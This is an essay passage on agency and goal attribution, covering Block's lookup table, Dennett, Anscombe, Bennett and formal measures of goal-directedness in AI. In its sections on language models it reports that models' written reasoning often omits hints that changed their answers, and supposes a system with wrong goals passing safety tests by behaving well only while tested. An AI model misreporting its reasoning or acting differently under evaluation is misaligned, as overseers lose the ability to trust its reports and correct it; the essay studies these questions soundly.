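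Block argued against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He first made the idea as strong as he could. Judges can be gullible or prejudiced, so he left them out and considered the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By intelligence he meant having any thought or reason at all. Something without it presumably has no intentions either.

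The machine works as follows.

1. English has a finite number of words, so there is a finite number of conversations that people could type in an hour. A very large team of programmers lists all those in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. To keep the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
2. Someone types a remark. The machine finds every listed conversation that begins with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence.
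3. The person types another remark. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly to everything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. The machine is a problem for other tests besides the Turing test. Someone who treats it as a rational aunt will predict it well, so it passes Dennett's test. It seems to pass the changed-conditions test too, because its list contains a suitable reply to every remark the person might have made instead.

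Some readers thought that Block was just changing the meaning of "intelligent". He answered with the example of Jones, a chess player who does well against two grandmasters at once, playing Black against the first and White against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, waits for the reply, and plays that reply on the first board. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so Jones is certain to score one point out of two. Anyone who learns his method will stop admiring his chess. Jones does intend something, perhaps to impress people, but when his rook attacks a queen, he doesn't intend the attack and may not notice it.

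In 1983 Christopher Peacocke described a similar case, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body with no brain by radio. The computer contains an enormous but finite list of instructions specifying what a typical human would do, given each possible past and each present stimulus. If this body sat down opposite Ana, it would frown, hesitate and defend its rook as a person would. Peacocke thought it was only a puppet, with no beliefs or desires. Block likewise argued that his machine could control a robot, because eyes and ears that registered the world in fine enough dots would receive only a finite number of different inputs in a given time.

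These examples don't imply that only things built like us can think. Block imagines getting to know Martians whose conversation and films we enjoy, then learning that their minds process information quite differently from ours. It would be crude prejudice to decide that they had never been intelligent. Block rules out at least one way of producing behaviour, reading it off a list, and leaves the others open.

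Some critics think the machine's behaviour would reveal its lack of intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the evidence lies in how it uses language, rather than how it works inside. For example, one might ask it about last week's news, which the programmers could not have foreseen. Block replies that a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years may still be intelligent, and that the programmers could make the machine imitate one.

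### Could such a table exist?

The size of the table is a more serious difficulty. Block considered an estimate on which there are about 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them. The number of possible conversations is then

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

Block pointed out that the programmers could save space by storing a single reply to each remark. The number of entries would then depend only on the possibilities for the person's fifty sentences, but it would still be about 10^750. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

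Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, was not impressed by a machine that is logically possible but physically impossible. He compared raising such a case to asking physicists what they would call a thing that attracted iron but lacked the internal alignment of a magnet. They would reply that if they ever found one, its name would be the least of their worries, because their whole theory depends on the attraction and the alignment occurring together. Dennett wrote that in our world only an intelligent, thinking agent will ever pass the Turing test. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed the physical side of the argument in a paper that he introduced in the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015). He concluded that any memorising machine small enough to fit in the universe would fail after a conversation too short to count as a Turing test.

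Block replied that the claim he opposed is about what intelligence is, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it even if nobody could build the machine. This seems right as a reply to Dennett's earlier statement that reliable predictability is "all there is" to having beliefs. But Dennett does not think that beliefs have an essence that must hold in every conceivable world. On his later view, it is enough that things that behave like believers do in fact have the necessary internal structure. He agrees that a head full of jelly could not sustain beliefs. Behaviour is then extremely good evidence of this structure, and a defender of the inner-state test can accept that.

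The argument from size also works only for long and varied behaviour, because in practice a table can produce a short stretch of purposeful behaviour. A table that answered every possible series of forty moves by Ana, with thirty legal moves each time, would need about 10^59 entries, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But tables already exist that give the result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and many chess programs consult them instead of calculating. A spectator who assumes that such a program wants to win will predict its moves very well in a rook ending, although the program is only looking them up.

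Dennett has another reply to these cases. A navigator who looks up his position in printed tables isn't mindless, because somebody did the trigonometry in advance. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing witty answers to every question he might be asked, we would admire him less, but they would still be his jokes. Dennett therefore takes a table of clever replies as a sign that an intelligent agent has been at work, even if we cannot tell from the table who it was. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) goes further and concludes that we cannot rule out without argument that the program itself is intelligent. Block would credit the programmers, which is compatible with most of what Dennett says about Wilde. The remaining disagreement is about whose intelligence the replies show, and this matters for attributing intentions. If Ben memorised his moves from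 a list that Ana's father wrote, the father may have intended each mistake, while Ben intended only to follow the list.

### Looking for goals inside AI systems

Language models are much too small to contain a table of conversations, so they must produce their text by some other internal process. Researchers can record a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs, and train a small program called a probe to extract information from them. This gives researchers a way to apply the inner-state test to models, which they don't have for Ben.

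An early attempt, by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera in 2024, used activations to classify whole models. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), Xu and Rivera trained some models with sparse feedback and others with dense feedback. Roughly, sparse feedback rewards a system only for reaching the end, while dense feedback rewards it all along the way. They assumed that sparse training produces goal-directedness and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. This method can show at most that different training leaves different traces. Calling one of those traces a goal relies on the assumption about sparse feedback, which a classifier cannot test.

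Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes could find goals. Two systems might pursue cheese by completely different internal means, so a probe trained on one could fail on the other. A mouse might also look for cheese while representing it only as something yellow. And it is hard to say what would distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from that of winning it by a certain margin. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to predict a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, however, because the networks sorted data points rather than pursuing goals. The test also used the networks' fixed weights, whereas a probe for goals would normally use a system's activations during a task.

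In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. They showed it the whole grid as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. The model made ten attempts at each of ten grids for every combination of size and wall density, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

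The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the useless key, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect it had learned from games that keys are worth having.

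They then asked whether the model's mistakes came from a weak goal or from a wrong picture of the grid, the same question as with Ben's lost rook. Their probe reconstructed a map from the activations and identified up to about 76% of the squares correctly. It was poor at locating walls, but on average it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were best moves on the reconstructed map. A large share of the errors may therefore have been sensible moves based on a wrong picture of the grid.

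Some of this agreement must be luck, because in open parts of a grid two of the four moves are often equally good. Agreement was highest in fairly open grids, where it reached 88%, and was only 37% in mazes. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, which suggests that the probe was recovering an imprecise version of whatever the model used. The researchers could explain more moves if they allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal.

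Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model had written out its reasoning, and 66.5% afterwards. It got all of the first five moves right in only about 7% of cases, though guessing would do so in about 0.1%. The accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from 75% to 60% after the reasoning. The model seems to have kept less information about the grid as it settled on a move.

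On Davidson's theory, a state must produce the action as well as be present. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's activations with ones from a grid in which the goal or the model was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probe had worked had no effect. They therefore leave open whether the states they found cause the model's moves. The study has so far found something like beliefs and short plans in the model, but the goal came from the researchers' instructions.

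### Asking "Why?"

Anscombe thought it was a mistake to look for a separate state that causes the action, because the answers to her question "Why?" already show how the action is organised. In her example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, and he works the pump to supply a house with water. If he knows the water is poisoned and means to use the poison, the next answers are that he is poisoning the people inside, and that he is doing so to remove a government. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares these descriptions to nested Russian dolls. Each describes the same action in a wider setting, and the man has to understand how one step brings about the next. He may also hope that a golden age will follow the government's removal, but if he has no idea how poisoning people would lead to one, bringing it about is not part of what he is doing.

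Anscombe remarked that if you want to say something true about a man's intentions, you have a strong chance of succeeding if you mention what he is actually doing. This is good advice, but it works better for immediate intentions than for the further intentions behind them. A spectator at a chess game who says that Ben means to move his rook will almost always be right. Saying that he means to attack his opponent's queen is a little riskier. Everyone wants to know whether he is attacking the queen in order to win or in order to look honest while he loses, but his present movements show this least.

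Anscombe thought that Ben himself knows he is attacking the queen without observing his hand and drawing a conclusion. Her best-known illustration is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective writes "butter" and the man has bought margarine, the detective's record is wrong. If the man's own list has "butter" on it and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did. Like the shopping list, the agent's knowledge of his action sets out what is to happen, so when the two disagree the mistake can be in the action.

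Davidson's man with the carbon paper is a difficulty for Anscombe's account. If all ten copies come out, he made ten copies intentionally, though he did not know at the time that he was making ten. One answer is that he knew a narrower description of his action, that he was pressing hard in order to make ten copies. On Anscombe's account, Ben then knows what he is aiming at, even when he has no idea whether he will succeed.

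Anscombe also did not think that agents can make their intentions whatever they like by announcing them. The man at the pump cannot escape a charge of murder by deciding afterwards that he only meant to earn his wages. She used cases like this against the idea that an intention is something added to an action from outside. If it were, she argued, a man chopping vegetables could attach any intention he liked to his movements, and his chopping could be part of his journey to work. Millgram points out that her opponents can easily reply that the intention directs the chopping, so it has to fit what the hands are doing. Anscombe denied that an action carries out an intention by being its effect, but given this reply, someone could accept her question "Why?" as a way of finding intentions and still think, with Davidson, that they are causes.

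### How well people know their own reasons

Anscombe's method depends on the answers people give, and psychologists have found that these can be sincere but wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. Only 12% chose the pair on the far left, while 40% chose the one on the far right, so position affected their choices. When asked for their reasons, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and almost all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

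Nisbett and Wilson explained this by suggesting that people often infer a plausible cause for their choice rather than observing the actual one. In support, they reported that people who only heard an experiment described tended to name the same causes as participants did. If they are right, the shopper's explanation of her choice is no better evidence of its cause than a stranger's explanation would be.

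This undermines self-report most where Davidson's theory relies on it, in identifying what caused an action. If Ben wanted the money but was also exhausted, he may not know which of the two made him lose the eighth game. The unreliability of such reports is less of a problem for Anscombe's account. The shoppers were wrong about why one pair had seemed better, but they knew that they were choosing stockings and trying to pick the best ones. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own plans better than observers do.

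Choice blindness is more troubling because it concerns what people chose. In the 2005 paper *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. In three of fifteen trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, and some praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had.

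The choices were trivial, though, and nobody had to act on them afterwards. Someone who has spent a week planning to throw a match has much more to remember, and would surely notice if a journalist congratulated him on trying to win. Still, the experiment shows that people can invent a reason for a past choice without noticing that they are inventing it, so an explanation Ben gives a month later for one move deserves little trust, and what he wrote to a friend the night before is better evidence.

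Ben may also lie. If he took the money, he will still answer "To win" when asked "Why?", as an honest player would. Investigators therefore compare what people say with what they do when they think nobody is checking.

### How well language models explain themselves

A language model is trained on many human explanations, so it could give a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not the account was true. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, gives a small, clear example. It traces how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two results. When asked how it had got the answer, the model gave the standard explanation, as the shoppers had. It described adding the ones and carrying, as children learn to do at school.

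In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested whether the explanations that models write before answering mention what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In these cases, anyone who relied on either model's written reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence. Both models date from early 2025 and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the percentages may no longer hold.

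Other work from the same year suggests that models are not always guessing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey added the activity pattern for a concept to a model's network and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. To test what models report about their intentions, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. Normally the model called the word an accident. If he had also planted the pattern for "bread" in its earlier activity, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and give a reason for choosing it. The transcript contained the same word in both cases, so the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal states. Planting a false state could still mislead it, much as a switched photograph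 misled people.

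## Is being predictable from a goal enough to make something an agent?

People misreport their reasons, and the inner states of people and machines are hard to read, so we often attribute a goal to something because doing so lets us predict what it will do. Dennett holds that this predictive success is enough to make something an agent. His critics mostly accept it as evidence of agency, but deny that it is enough. Their simplest argument is that everything would then count as an agent, because any behaviour can be predicted from some goal.

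### A lectern that wants to stay where it is

Dennett raised this problem himself in a lecture. Suppose the lectern in front of him is a fully rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would not move, and the lectern doesn't. The prediction never fails, so the lectern seems to be an agent with a goal.

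We can find a goal that fits any behaviour. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. We can set its utility to 1 if it does what it in fact does in each situation, and 0 if it does anything else. Twitching then always gets the highest possible score, so it is the best way for the creature to get what it "wants". We can also fit a goal to a single record of behaviour because, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out, an agent could value exactly that history above every other. If a creature acts at random, we can say that it values all outcomes equally, which makes every policy equally good.

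So every policy maximises some utility function. If having a goal meant only this, we would learn nothing about Ben by hearing that he had one.

The thermostat is a harder case because the goal we ascribe to it is a natural one, not one we invented afterwards. We can say that it wants the room at 20 degrees, believes the room is colder, and so switches on the boiler. Dennett was happy to talk this way, and also to say that clams think there is danger about and that apple trees are cautious about concluding that spring has come. He admitted that some of these descriptions were only useful metaphors, or worse, but found it interesting that ascribing beliefs and desires to such things worked even a little.

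### What a goal has to add

Dennett replies that ascribing beliefs and desires to the lectern gives us no predictive power we lacked before. We already knew that it would stand still, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With a person, an animal or a chess computer, ascribing them is often the only practical way to predict behaviour.

It is hard to rule out the thermostat as an agent on the grounds that we can predict it without mentioning a goal, since a householder may find the goal helpful even if an engineer doesn't need it. Dennett treats the difference between thermostats and people as one of degree. The thermostat's "beliefs" are hardly about heat, because the same device, connected to other equipment, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose we give it eyes that recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December,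 and the job of buying its own fuel. It then becomes much harder to find another task it could do without being rebuilt, so fewer interpretations of its beliefs fit. Dennett sees no particular moment in this process at which the device starts to have real beliefs.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a firmer rule, the "unity condition": we may ascribe beliefs and desires only when they bring together episodes of behaviour that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. We can describe everything it does in terms of the chemical and the movement, so we have no reason to mention wanting food. Another animal, which gets food in many different ways in response to many different sights and smells, meets the condition. Its situations have in common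 only that it can do something in each to get food, and its movements only that they tend to get it. Bennett allows for mistakes by requiring only that the situation resemble, for the animal, one in which the movement would work.

Thermostats fail this condition because the rule "when it is cold, the switch closes" describes all of their behaviour. The condition also helps us choose between goals. A monkey that gives an alarm call may want its companions to climb a tree, or it may want them to believe a leopard is nearby. The second attribution is better if the monkey also calls when its companions would use the information in some way other than climbing.

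Ben's moves are varied enough to satisfy Bennett. He uses different pieces in different positions, and if he is playing honestly, his moves have in common that each looked to him like a good way to win. But Bennett gives no figure for how much a goal must unify, so we still have to judge when a mechanical description is good enough.

### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this judgement into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule that connects inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal that it pursues. An observer lists many possible devices and many possible agents, begins with equal confidence in the two kinds of description, and applies Bayes' rule to the behaviour:

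P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the agents on the list, and D is the same average over the devices. Both averages give more weight to descriptions that the observer thought more likely at the start.

A falling stone counts as a device, because Newton's laws give its path directly, whereas saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, counts as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is a short description, while describing the network as a device takes an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

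Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that they moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device was a table that gave the next move from the previous move and what was in front of the triangle. About 10^14 such tables are possible. Each agent headed for one balloon but sometimes made a mistake.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis made its path more than 200 million times as probable as the agent hypothesis did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis made the path about 940 times as probable as the device hypothesis did. That ratio rose to nearly 100,000 when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because the difficulty of reaching that balloon outweighed the detours. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although an onlooker might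 have said that it wanted to avoid walls. Random movement fitted neither hypothesis well, and the calculation gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device.

Whether something looks like an agent depends on which kinds of agent the observer has considered. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It looked like a device if the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, and like an agent if the observer allowed for an occasional change. The same could happen with Ben if he set out to win and then took the money halfway through the match.

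This method deals with the lectern and the twitching creature by penalising goals that we make up to fit the behaviour. In the grid, "make exactly these moves" was not on the list of goals. A more general version admits every goal a computer program can express, but halves a goal's starting weight for each extra bit in its description. The 196-bit goal of playing exactly Ben's forty moves therefore starts with a weight of roughly 1 in 10^59, far below checkmate's.

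The general version has its own difficulty, as Orseau and colleagues point out. A device can work out the best way to reach a goal and then do it, so any agent can also be described as a device. That description is longer only by the length of the planning program, so the evidence for agency can never exceed a fixed amount, however long we watch. They suggest also penalising descriptions for the computing time they use. But this penalises devices, but not agents, for the time spent planning, and might make everything look like an agent, so they propose doubling the penalty for describing a goal. The doubling is only an example, and a different penalty would move the border between agents and devices. They accept that the result is a subjective probability, which reflects the observer's background knowledge as well as the system.

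### A score in bits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a goal improves our predictions of a system's behaviour, without deciding whether the system is an agent. It starts from the noisy-rational model, in which an agent usually picks better options but sometimes errs, and errs less when more is at stake. Without this noise, only a perfect player could count as playing to win. For each level of success, the paper uses the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so that the model assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and how well it achieves it.

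They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given utility function it is

MEG = the highest value, over all levels of noise, of the average of [log₂ q − log₂(1/n)], added up over all decisions

Here q is the probability the model gives to the option the system takes, and n is the number of options. The second term is what we would get by guessing at random, so the score measures how much better the goal predicts than chance does.

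Suppose that Ben repeatedly chooses between two moves, one better than the other for winning, and picks the better one 90% of the time. The model predicts him best when its noise is set so that it does the same. His score is then

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.53 bits per decision

If he picks each move half the time, both logarithms are log₂ 1 = 0 and so is his score.

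| How often the system picks the better of two options | Score per decision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |

MEG gives the system in the last row, which reliably avoids the better option, the same score as one that reliably takes it, because both are equally predictable from the goal. By this measure, a Ben who throws every game could be as "directed" towards winning as a Ben who plays superbly. MacDermott and his co-authors mention an easy remedy: making the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

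To deal with made-up goals, the observer chooses in advance which outcomes the goal may concern. If these include the system's own actions, any system that acts without randomness can get the maximum score for the goal of doing whatever it does. Measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it writes would therefore be pointless. If we consider only goals about the result of Ben's game, we can't attribute to him the goal of making those exact moves. The lectern scores 0 because it has only one option, so a random guess predicts its behaviour perfectly.

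The thermostat, however, gets the maximum MEG score, because it has two options and always takes the one that brings the room closer to the chosen temperature. MEG compares how well the goal predicts behaviour with how well random choice does, whereas Bennett and Orseau compare the goal with the best mechanical description. A high MEG score therefore meets only part of Dennett's requirement, since a simpler description might predict the system just as well.

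A high score can also point to the wrong goal. In one experiment, a program had to cross a windy grid without going over a cliff. The best possible program scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but only 16.8 when the goal was to reach any of three squares. More policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the program is aiming for that goal. The researchers then searched for whichever goal best predicted the program's behaviour. The scores stayed above 30, because the program always headed for the nearest part of the goal area, as if that part were its only goal. Similarly, if Ben always tries the same trap, we might conclude that he wants one particular checkmate when he would be happy with any win.

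### A position that nobody could win

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal that it cannot affect. Every policy then does equally well at the goal, and the most random of them picks all options equally often. Predictions based on the goal are therefore no better than chance, whatever the system does.

Suppose that in the ninth game Ben reaches a position in which every legal move is certain to lose. From then on he scores 0 for winning, however carefully he plays. He may still want to win, but his moves can no longer provide evidence of it. The researchers describe their measure as one of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

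Few positions against a human opponent are hopeless in this sense. Suppose Ben has two moves, one certain to lose and the other setting a trap that Ana would fall into once in a thousand games. Multiplying a utility function by a constant does not change the score, so a tiny chance counts for as much as a large one. If Ben sets the trap 90% of the time when he has such a choice, he scores 0.53 bits per decision, just as he would if the trap always worked. But if Ana would never fall into it, the same choices score 0. Ben can't tell which kind of opponent Ana is, and he tries equally hard in both cases, so it is odd that his score depends on which kind she is.

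### Mice, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard use similar cases to argue against measures of this kind. In one, a mouse runs around a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. They object that by this standard any agent is directed towards anything beyond its influence. MEG gives the mouse a score of 0, but they reply that 0 is also the highest score possible in that grid, so all behaviour there is equally directed at cheese.

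This reply is weak if the score measures evidence, because the grid provides no evidence. The example is a stronger objection when the mouse does have the goal. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of the grid really is looking for cheese, just as the alchemists were looking for the philosopher's stone, but it still scores 0.

The next example supposes that a stone craves cheese. The stone cannot move, so its random behaviour is the same as its best behaviour. As Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, the rule about goals that a system cannot affect already covers this case. They then replace the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse falls into whichever way it goes. If we count only whether the mouse falls in, its choices make no difference and it scores 0. If we also count where it goes first, it may score well for some goal. So whether the mouse counts as collecting black holes depends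 on how we describe the outcomes. Ben's lost position is similar, because his moves can't be evidence that he wants to win but may be evidence that he wants to hold out as long as possible.

In the last case, two mice race for one piece of cheese. MEG treats everything except the agent as an environment that behaves according to fixed probabilities, but here each mouse's best move depends on the other's. If one mouse sees the other run away from the cheese, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The rival may be reasoning about it in the same way. Methods from game theory can handle some of these problems, but they require assumptions about what each mouse knows, and the calculations soon become too large.

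Chess is slightly easier because the players take turns, but Ben has the same problem when Ana leaves her queen undefended. We could treat Ana as part of his environment and estimate her replies from her past games. This is reasonable if she plays much the same way against everyone, but less so if she has prepared specifically for Ben.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure, because it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They are right that the question has no definite answer until we choose the outcomes and the model. But once we have chosen them, the goal's predictive accuracy is objective, and this is all the objectivity that Dennett claimed for the intentional stance. A calculation can also have an answer even if it is too large for us to do.

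### Choosing what the agent believes

The mouse's behaviour in the empty grid makes sense if we judge it by the world the mouse believes it is in, which contains cheese. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) build on this idea in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe an agent by the environment it supposedly thinks it is in and a rule for what counts as success there. An attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour would give it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that imagined environment, regardless of what the real environment is like.

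The mouse and the alchemists now count as pursuing their goals, but so does everything else. McGregor and his co-authors prove that for any behaviour without randomness, there is an imagined environment in which only that behaviour is best. The proof uses a world in which any departure from the behaviour makes success impossible. For example, Ben may believe that a demon will ruin him unless he plays exactly the moves he does. Knowing how he would answer every possible move of Ana's would not help, because the demon's instructions can cover all of those too. Even complete knowledge of how a system would respond to its inputs therefore cannot rule out a trivial attribution.

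No goal can single out random behaviour in this way, because choosing at random amounts to mixing several fixed policies, and the mixture can only be best if each of them is equally good. Agents with limited abilities can be exceptions, which the mathematical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), studies. For example, a forgetful driver wants to take the second of two identical exits but can never remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit gives him a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of taking the second, which is the best he can do.

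An attribution can also fit someone's behaviour perfectly and still be misleading about what they believe. Suppose a man has to get a message to a colleague and has emailed it, knowing that his emails arrive nine times out of ten. If it arrived, she is still at her desk, and if it didn't, she has gone home. He has time for one call. He should ring her at home, because a call to the office would only repeat a message she already has. Someone who watched him dial might conclude that he thinks she is at home, when he thinks she is probably at her desk. McGregor and his co-authors prove more generally that an agent that needs to succeed only once should act as if it has not yet succeeded, even when it probably has.

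McGregor and colleagues call their main result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and say that it challenges Orseau's approach. If every fixed pattern of behaviour is the best way to pursue some goal, no such pattern can by itself show that a system is not an agent. But Orseau's calculation requires only that some goals be simpler or more likely than others, not that some behaviour fit no goal, and the demon's long list of instructions would start with almost no weight. The theorem does show that the calculation's result depends mostly on this weighting. McGregor and colleagues have no such weighting. They acknowledge that their account does not yet provide a way to tell which attributions are better, and they doubt that beliefs like the one about the demon would ever help to explain a real agent.

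### Predictions in new conditions

A simple goal that predicts a system's behaviour better than any mechanical description can still fail to predict it when conditions change. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on what Dennett's view means for AI safety, argues that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. On this view, we should stop debating whether future AI systems will "be agents" and ask how much sense it makes to treat them as agents.

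Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this may be a good account of the human concept of agency but cannot support arguments about the dangers of AI. People who make those arguments predict that a system will do something new and harmful once it is deployed, because it is pursuing the wrong goal. If "pursuing a goal" only means that the system's behaviour so far has been predictable from that goal, we have no reason to expect its behaviour to stay predictable from the goal in new circumstances. Shah thinks we need to know something else to make that prediction, such as how the system works inside, what kinds of behaviour its training tends to produce, or how similar systems have behaved as they became more capable.

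The CoinRun program that ignored the coin shows why this matters. We couldn't have used any score based on its training levels to tell whether it was after the coin or the right-hand end. As MacDermott and his co-authors say, MEG has this limitation too, because it measures prediction only in the conditions where we observe the system.

One reply to Shah is to make the test stricter, so that a system has a goal only if the goal would still predict its behaviour in new conditions. This preserves Dennett's idea of what an agent is. Facts about mechanisms and training then explain why the predictions succeed, and we also need those facts to find a goal that will keep predicting well. The reply seems right about the concept, but Shah's practical point still holds, because nobody can tell whether a system passes the stricter test just by counting past successes. The stricter test is also much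 closer to the changed-conditions test.

The most useful evidence would come from conditions in which the goal and the best description that doesn't mention a goal predict different things. An observer should write down both before changing the conditions. For years, "it keeps the room at 20 degrees" and "it switches on when it is cold" may predict a thermostat's behaviour equally well. But if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on, as only the second description predicts. A person who wanted to be warm would soon turn the heater off.

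If a system kept passing such tests as conditions grew less like the earlier ones, there would be a strong case for calling it an agent with that goal. A large enough version of Block's lookup table could also pass them, so anyone who denies that the table is an agent must also examine how a system works internally. Arghal and colleagues give a practical reason to do this too: a system with the wrong goals might behave well in a safety test because doing so served those goals. Its testers would correctly predict its behaviour from a goal it did not have, and their predictions might not fail until after the test. To guard against this, they would need to find the states that represent its goal, change them, and check that its behaviour changes to match.

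## Can something be an agent if its goals do not predict it?

Dennett wrote that reliable predictability is all there is to being a true believer. This commits him to the claim that anything we can predict from beliefs and desires really has them, and to the converse, that anything with beliefs and desires must be predictable from them. The converse would be false if some agent had a goal that didn't help us predict its behaviour.

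Game players are plausible examples of agents whose goals do not predict their behaviour. A weak chess player and a world champion both want to win, but the weak player makes bad moves and the champion makes moves that hardly anyone foresees. In other games, a player who wants to win has to stop the opponent from predicting what he will do.

### The boy at the lemonade stand

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (first published in 1981), argued that Dennett's method assumes a rationality people don't have. An ideally rational system would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and would never contradict itself. Stich imagines an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. The computer may have been down and he miscalculated the setting by hand, or he may have seen an asteroid through the window but forgotten to allow for its gravity. We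 understand both explanations immediately, but neither could be true of an ideally rational system. Stich concluded that if we replaced our ordinary idea of belief with Dennett's, we could no longer describe people's mistakes, and we would lose much of our practice of blaming and excusing them.

Dennett claimed that when a prediction fails, we first suppose that the agent lacked information or wanted something else, and only later question its rationality. Stich thought this was wrong about what people do. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Similarly, a chess teacher whose pupil loses a rook will usually suppose that the pupil isn't very good at chess yet.

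Stich found two possible answers in Dennett's writings. The "hard line" keeps the ideal of perfect rationality and holds that, where people fall short of it, there is no coherent way to describe what they believe. Stich replied that we can coherently describe the beliefs of a man who has miscalculated his bank balance. He also doubted that evolution would bring people close to the ideal. For example, an animal that falls ill after one meal may do best to avoid all food that looks similar, and so have many false beliefs about which foods are harmful.

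The "soft line" is to model an agent as imperfect, with particular limits of memory and reasoning, and to choose whichever limits best predict its behaviour. Dennett was uneasy about this, and compared fixing a permissible amount of irrationality to adding a rule to chess that counts a game as legal if it has no more than a certain number of illegal moves. But in *True Believers*, he starts from perfect rationality and revises downwards as circumstances require, though he sets the hard cases aside.

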